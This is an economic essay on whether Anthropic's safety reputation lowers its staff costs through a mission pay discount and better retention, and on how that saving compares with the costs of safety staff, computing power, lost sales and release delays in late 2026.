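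However, *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found no such problem in an experiment in Mexico. Advertising a public-sector job at 5,000 pesos a month instead of 3,750 attracted abler applicants who were no less motivated by public service. The results may differ because the Ugandan job was new, so people had to guess from the pay what kind of work it was. Anthropic is famous, and applicants can learn about its mission in other ways. But they disagree about whether it still puts that mission first, and an average stake of $44 million may persuade some of them that it doesn't.

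### Testing motives in interviews

Anthropic's most direct attempt to deal with the problem is to ask candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. It isn't clear how standard the question is. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them. Some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash, and others remember a more general question about safety steps that could reduce revenue.

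People also disagree about whether the question is new. Two former employees said it had not been part of the interview before, while posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, show that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had some kind of culture interview "since day one". These accounts can all be true if the interview is old and the question was added as the shares became more valuable.

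An interview can select people, but it doesn't change what they gain or lose afterwards. It also works less well when few applicants are committed to the mission. Suppose it passes 90% of committed applicants and 20% of the others. In the earlier example of 300 applicants, half of them committed, 82% of those who pass are committed. With 3,000 applicants, 300 of them committed, the figure is only 33%. If coaching raises the pass rate of uncommitted applicants to 50%, it falls to 17%.

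Candidates can easily prepare for the question now that it is public, and an honest answer can count against them. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. An interviewer who rejects that answer may be turning away a frank person for someone better at pretending. The question might still be useful as a warning, because someone who hears it has less reason to feel cheated if the company later makes a decision that costs her money.

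### Fixed offers

Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay stops people who care most about money from bargaining for more than their colleagues. It also keeps committed people from being paid less because they didn't ask for more. It does little about the incentives that shares create, since everyone still gets shares.

Fixed offers also don't produce equal results. If two equally skilled engineers each received $1 million of shares, one in August 2025 and the other just before the listing, the first engineer's shares could have been worth more than 20 times the second's when the company went public. Among Anthropic's staff, the luck of joining early has made a bigger difference to pay than the tenfold gap Amodei objected to in Meta's offers.

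### Pledges and matched donations

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they keep this promise, a 5% fall in the share price costs a founder about $200 million instead of $1 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can keep control of the company even if they donate their wealth (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*).

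A pledge weakens the founders' selfish reasons to protect the share price, but they may still have unselfish ones, because the other $800 million of the loss falls on charities. A founder who thinks those charities will save lives, or make AI safer, might be as reluctant to lose that money as his own. The pledges also don't bind the other 5,300 employees.

Anthropic's founders almost certainly sold shares as part of the offering, before the price fell, though some critics saw the sales as a bad sign. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reported that the founders had filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares. That matches the value, at $83 each, of the 23.6 million shares that Anthropic's prospectus of 17 November had already listed for sale by existing shareholders. Each founder sold about $280 million, or 1.4% of their stake.

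Matching employees' donations is a more interesting incentive, because it is a form of pay that only generous people want. Suppose a company adds one share for every share an employee gives to charity. A researcher who plans to donate $500,000 a year can then direct $1 million to charity, so a rival without matching would have to pay her another $500,000 to let her do as much good. Someone who plans to keep all her shares gets nothing from the match. The offer therefore attracts committed donors without the company having to rely on what candidates say in interviews.

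Donation matching is also expensive. It added $2.0 billion to Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than the company's entire staff bill of $1.7 billion and equals about $377,000 per employee. The Information called this *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The charge involved no cash and may not recur at that size, but it is far larger than any plausible mission discount. If matching helps attract altruistic researchers, the company is paying a premium for them, and that premium goes to charities.

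Matching doesn't remove the conflict over safety either. An employee who has promised her shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot, and the match doubles what the charity loses if the price falls before she gives them away.

### Limits on selling

Vesting gives staff more reason to stay than selling limits do, because a researcher who resigns during the restricted period keeps her vested shares and can sell them when the limits end. The limits mainly stop the price from falling because too many shares are sold at once. According to MarketWatch, another 1.3 billion shares, including some that belong to investors, become available for sale in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more follow after the annual results.

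The limits are unwelcome for safety because they force staff to keep most of their wealth in the company, so a costly safety step hurts them more. An employee with $44 million of shares would lose $2.2 million if the price fell 5%. If she could sell 45% of her shares at once, she would reduce that loss to $1.2 million. But she can sell only 10% until the annual results, which leaves a loss of about $2.0 million. Anthropic considered restrictions even longer than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

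Selling in stages reduces the risk that many people become free to leave on the same day. It may also stop a temporary price from making some colleagues much richer than others. But staff who sell as soon as they can aren't necessarily losing faith in the company. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that workers at the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing lost money when the price fell sharply.

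Preset sales could do more for safety. Anthropic considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through trading plans set up in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. If an employee had to sell an eighth of her shares every three months, after a year she would have half of them left and half as much to lose if a model were delayed. She also couldn't rush to sell before the company announced the delay. The plan would have to be compulsory to have much effect, because the people most confident in the share price would otherwise keep all their shares.

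Paying staff in cash would remove the conflict more completely. At the third quarter's rate, replacing Anthropic's share pay would cost about $4.4 billion a year in cash, which the company also needs for computing power. Cash pay would also remove the unvested shares that give people a reason to stay, and it's unclear how many would stay for the mission without them.

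## How much of the cost of safety could the saving cover?

Based on Anthropic's late-2026 figures, a reputation for safety might save between $0.2 billion and $2.5 billion a year on staff. Even the low end would pay for more than 100 safety researchers. The high end would also cover a lot of computing power, but a long wait between models could cost more than $2.5 billion in a single quarter. Nobody outside the company knows its mission discount or safety cost, so any total is only an illustration. The estimate mainly helps separate costs that are about as large as the saving from those that are much larger.

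To put numbers on the offset ratio, suppose a company has a payroll of P and its staff accept a fraction d less than their outside pay. Its reputation also prevents a fraction t of the staff from leaving each year, and each departure would have cost c years' pay. Then

offset ratio = P × [d/(1 − d) + t × c] ÷ yearly safety cost

The formula has d/(1 − d) instead of d because P is what the company pays after the discount. With a 25% discount, staff who could earn $100 million elsewhere cost $75 million, so the company saves $25 million, or a third of its payroll.

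### Anthropic's payroll

Anthropic's staff bill of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 includes $1.07 billion in shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). 杨 puts the total staff bill for the first nine months at $4.8 billion, a yearly rate of $6.4 billion, or about $1.2 million for each of the 5,300 employees. The third quarter alone gives a yearly rate of $6.8 billion.

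Shares make up most of staff pay, so they would also make up most of the saving. If staff accepted 5% less in both salary and shares, Anthropic would save about $340 million a year, but only around $130 million of that would be cash. The rest would be shares it doesn't have to grant, which helps existing shareholders but doesn't directly pay for chips. Anthropic can easily manage without that $130 million, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

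The payroll will probably rise a lot. EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic had yet to record a further $32.3 billion in costs for shares it had promised staff, about $6.1 million per employee. Spread evenly over four years, that would be $8.1 billion a year, compared with $4.3 billion at the third quarter's rate. With salaries and benefits, the payroll would be about $10.6 billion, and the same percentage discount would save two thirds more than it does on $6.4 billion.

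### The saving on pay

No one has measured a mission discount at an AI developer, so the table applies discounts found among other workers to the $6.4 billion payroll.

| Discount | Source | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Best-rated Swedish companies, following the same man | $0.10 billion |
| 4.1% | Best-rated Swedish companies, comparing different men | $0.27 billion |
| 5% | Round number for the example | $0.34 billion |
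| 13% | Stern's biologists, without university and postdoctoral offers | $0.96 billion |
| 25% | Stern's headline estimate | $2.13 billion |

The smaller discounts are more believable for Anthropic. A 25% discount is at the high end even for biologists. It would mean that the average Anthropic employee, including recruiters and accountants, could earn $400,000 more a year elsewhere. A 5% discount implies a gap of $63,000, which seems easier to maintain while hiring thousands of people.

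### The saving on turnover

Anthropic's two-year retention rate was 13 percentage points higher than OpenAI's in SignalFire's data. In a company of 5,300 people, that would mean about 690 fewer departures over two years, or 345 a year. If replacing each person costs a year's pay, the company would save $0.41 billion, more than it would save from a 5% discount on pay.

A year's pay is a guess at the cost of replacing someone, and evidence from ordinary jobs suggests a lower number. Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn reviewed 30 case studies in *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees* (2012) and found that replacing a worker typically costs about 20% of annual salary, but as much as 213% for some senior executives. At Anthropic's average pay, the savings would be $83 million at 20% and $880 million at 213%.

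Researchers may be nearer the upper figure, because they often work in teams that take years to build. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied what happened to the collaborators of US inventors who died young. Eight years after the death, the collaborators were earning 4% less, and their patents, weighted by how often others cited them, had fallen by 15%. A resignation is less final than a death, but it also breaks up a team, and the researcher may take what she knows to a rival.

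Anthropic's rapid growth makes the cost of turnover harder to estimate. The company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It must have hired at least 2,500 people a year, so another 345 hires would add about 14% to its existing recruiting department's work. But when most of a team is new, losing one of the few people who know how everything works may hurt the team more than usual.

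After a company's share price has soared, an employee's departure can even save shareholders money. Suppose an engineer is due to receive shares worth $5 million in each of the next two years, because the company promised them when they were worth a tenth as much. If she leaves, she forfeits $10 million. An equally able replacement might want $1 million of shares a year, so shareholders would save $8 million before the cost of hiring and training. Her loyalty keeps her knowledge in the company, but it is expensive for shareholders.

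The company also can't get the largest possible savings on both pay and turnover. If a researcher would give up to 25% of her pay for the mission and the company already pays her 25% less than the market rate, any rival that offers the market rate can tempt her. Adding a large pay discount to a large retention benefit therefore counts some of her commitment to the mission twice.

With that warning, three cases cover most of the plausible range:

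| Case | Discount | Cost of replacing one person | Total yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% | A fifth of a year's pay | $0.19 billion |
| Middle | 5% | A year's pay | $0.75 billion |
| High | 25% | A year's pay | $2.5 billion |

All three cases assume that safety explains the whole 13-point lead in retention. Shares, colleagues and autonomy probably explain part of it, so even the middle case probably overstates the saving somewhat.

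### Safety staff and computing power

No leading developer seems to publish its total safety spending. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus give totals for staff and computing but don't separate safety from other work. The relevant cost is only the part that a careless rival would avoid, which excludes work that even a careless company has to do, such as stopping its model from insulting customers.

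The few public numbers on what AI companies devote to safety are promises, recommendations or rough counts. Daniel Kokotajlo counted about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of future systems before the departures of 2024. That was roughly 4% of OpenAI's staff, which numbered about 770 at the end of 2023, not counting people who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI also promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, but broke that promise. Spread evenly, the 20% would have come to about 5% a year.

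Some researchers think developers should spend far more. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

If a tenth of Anthropic's employees work on safety and earn the company's average, they cost $0.64 billion a year, a little less than the middle estimate of the staff saving. The comparison doesn't depend on the size of the payroll, because both amounts grow with it. Ignoring turnover, a 5% discount on everybody's pay covers the discounted wages of about 5% of the staff, and a 25% discount covers those of a third.

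EconoTimes reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as on staff. At that rate, each 1% of its computing power costs about $180 million a year. The middle saving would pay for about 4% of the company's computing power, and the low saving for only 1%.

Extra chips for safety tests probably cost more than that, because Anthropic has been buying computing power at the higher short-term price. Its short-term computing cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, more than it spent on all computing per quarter, on average, in the first half.

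### Refused sales and the Pentagon

The contract at the center of the Pentagon dispute was small compared with the possible saving on staff. Anthropic announced the two-year agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025, with a value of up to $200 million. That is an average of at most $100 million a year in revenue, and less in profit. Even a 5% discount on staff pay would save several times the amount lost.

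The wider consequences of the refusal could be much more expensive. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A divided federal appeals court upheld that label in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Companies that do business with the government may hesitate to use Claude.

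To compare lost customers with staff savings, it helps to know how much profit a lost sale would have brought. Anthropic's computing bill, including the cost of training models, was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If it loses a dollar of sales, it can save at most 55 cents on computing and still has to pay its staff, so it probably loses at least 45 cents of profit, and 50 cents is a reasonable round estimate.

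Rijo reported that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. If each paid exactly $10 million and half of that was profit, losing 68 of them would cancel the saving from a 5% discount. Because they each paid more than that, losing fewer than 68 would be enough.

There is no sign of a loss on this scale, but it would be hard to see. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was more than 1,000% higher than a year earlier, so the company could have lost several large customers and still grown very fast. The dispute also brought it new users, as its rise in the app store charts showed. On net, the refusal could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars or made it money.

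### Later releases

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $184 million a day. The middle saving of $0.75 billion a year equals about four days of revenue, and the high saving about two weeks. A delay that affects much of the company's sales can therefore cost more than its reputation for safety saves on staff.

Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%. Each day of delay then costs $18 million in sales, and a delay of about six and a half weeks costs $0.85 billion, or 5% of the quarter's revenue. If half of that is profit, the company loses $0.42 billion in profit. The middle saving could pay for one such delay a year, but probably not two.

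Some of the lost sales might come back once the model is released. But customers who have switched to a rival may not return, and rivals are competing hard on price. Nolan found that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so an ordinary commercial decision can cost nearly as much in one quarter as the middle case saves in a year.

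A wait between models could be far more expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and would reach about $25 billion in the fourth if it grew at the same rate. The table shows how that quarter's revenue would change if all of the company's growth came 60 or 90 days late.

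| Delay to growth | Lost sales in the quarter | Lost profit, at half of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $5.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 90 days | $7.8 billion | $3.9 billion |

Either loss is larger than the high estimate of a full year's saving. But the loss figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because much of Anthropic's growth comes from customers starting to use its existing models. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could also keep selling the stronger model during the wait, so the wait might not reduce its sales until the next model arrived late.

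The cost of waiting also depends on whether rivals wait. If Anthropic waits alone, customers can move to a better model from OpenAI or Google, but if the law makes everyone wait, nobody loses customers to a less careful company. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Staff savings of a few billion dollars at most would do little to change that decision.

### The offset ratio

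The next table adds the costs one at a time, on the assumption that a tenth of the staff and 5% of the computing power go to safety. For lost sales, it includes the $0.42 billion of profit from one delayed release and $0.05 billion from the Pentagon contract.

| Costs included | Yearly cost | Ratio, low saving | Ratio, middle saving | Ratio, high saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | $0.64 billion | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
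| Staff and computing | $1.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Staff, computing and lost sales | $2.0 billion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| All of these and a 60-day delay to growth | $4.8 billion | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The saving covers the whole ordinary cost of safety only in the high case, which assumes a pay discount that nobody has found among AI researchers. In the middle case, it covers the safety staff and part of the computing. That would help a company that already wants to be careful, but it wouldn't persuade one that cares only about profit.

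A company could cover a larger share of its safety costs with the saving by choosing cheaper safety work, but the cheapest measures aren't necessarily the most important. The staff saving might roughly cover the cost of a team that studies how models behave. If that team finds something alarming, the right response may be to hold back a model for months, and the saving would cover only a small part of the cost of that delay.

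### Why the ratio will probably fall

A mission discount is worth most to a company that spends most of its money on staff, as Anthropic once did. In 2023, Anthropic's staff cost more than twice its revenue, so a 5% discount would have been worth more than 10% of its revenue.

| Period | Staff costs as a share of revenue | Value of a 5% discount as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 46% | 2.4% |
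| First half of 2026 | 19% | 1.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10% | 0.5% |

The saving has grown in dollars because the payroll has grown. But the costs of lost sales and delays rise with revenue, which has grown much faster. The saving might therefore cover most of a young developer's safety costs, but only a small part of them a few years later.

Computing already costs more than pay, and the gap is likely to widen. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages $45 billion a year, seven times the current payroll. If safety tests and safety training take a fixed share of computing power, their cost will rise with that spending, whatever happens to wages.

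Research by AI could have an even larger effect. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that AI might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerating progress. Eight days later, it said the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If AI models do more of the research, a developer needs fewer people for the same results but more chips to run the models, and chips cost a careful company as much as any other.

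Suppose automation lets Anthropic halve its payroll to $3.2 billion while its computing bill doubles from $18 billion to $36 billion. A 5% pay discount would then save $0.17 billion instead of $0.34 billion, and using 5% of the computing power for safety would cost $1.8 billion instead of $0.9 billion. The discount would cover 9% of that cost, down from 38%.

So far, however, Anthropic has hired more people as its models have improved. AI could also make safety work cheaper, if models can run tests that now take a researcher weeks. The ratio would then fall less, and how much less would depend on whether safety work becomes cheaper as quickly as other research.

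Automation might also make the remaining researchers more important. If 500 people direct work that once took 5,000, each is responsible for ten times as much research. Losing one to a rival would then cost far more than a year's average pay. Their loyalty could therefore be worth a lot, even though the saving on their wages would be small.

### What a payroll calculation misses

The best argument that these figures understate the value of a reputation for safety is that it may attract better researchers as well as cheaper ones. The offset ratio doesn't count this, and fairly small differences in the quality of research could be worth more than the whole saving.

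At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. If better researchers raised that by 2%, and half of the increase were profit, the company would make another $0.68 billion a year, almost as much as the middle saving. A training method that cut its computing needs by 5% would be worth about $0.9 billion a year, and a small team might well invent one.

According to 杨, Anthropic says in its prospectus that the density of talent matters more than its quantity. 杨 puts Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee at $6.6 million, compared with estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are better, because its own figure was only $1.4 million a year earlier, and its researchers can't have become almost five times as good in a year. Most of the rise must come from greater demand for AI and from the chips that serve it.

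There is better evidence that exceptional scientists help the people around them. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The quality-adjusted output of the scientists' collaborators fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. If an AI researcher has 50 close collaborators who earn average pay, and her presence makes each of them 5% more productive, her help is worth about $3 million a year.

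This is far below the $100 million a year that Meta reportedly offered some researchers. Meta must have expected them to contribute much more, perhaps by improving a model that hundreds of millions of people use. If Meta was right, and a reputation for safety keeps ten such people at Anthropic, their work could be worth up to $1 billion a year more than that of ordinary replacements. That is more than the middle saving on all 5,300 employees.

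But Meta may have been wrong about what its recruits were worth. Kabir gives the example of a researcher who left after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. A company that outbids everyone else for a person whose value is uncertain has often overestimated that value. Meta's offers therefore reflect what one very rich company was willing to risk, and are probably higher than the value a typical recruit would have added.

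A careful developer also gains only if its caution attracts more talent than it drives away. Some brilliant researchers may choose a rival because they want to publish everything, release models quickly or work without a safety review. If a company attracts ten exceptional people through its caution and loses eight, its net gain is two. Outsiders can't observe this net gain or loss, which could affect the company's finances more than any discount on pay.
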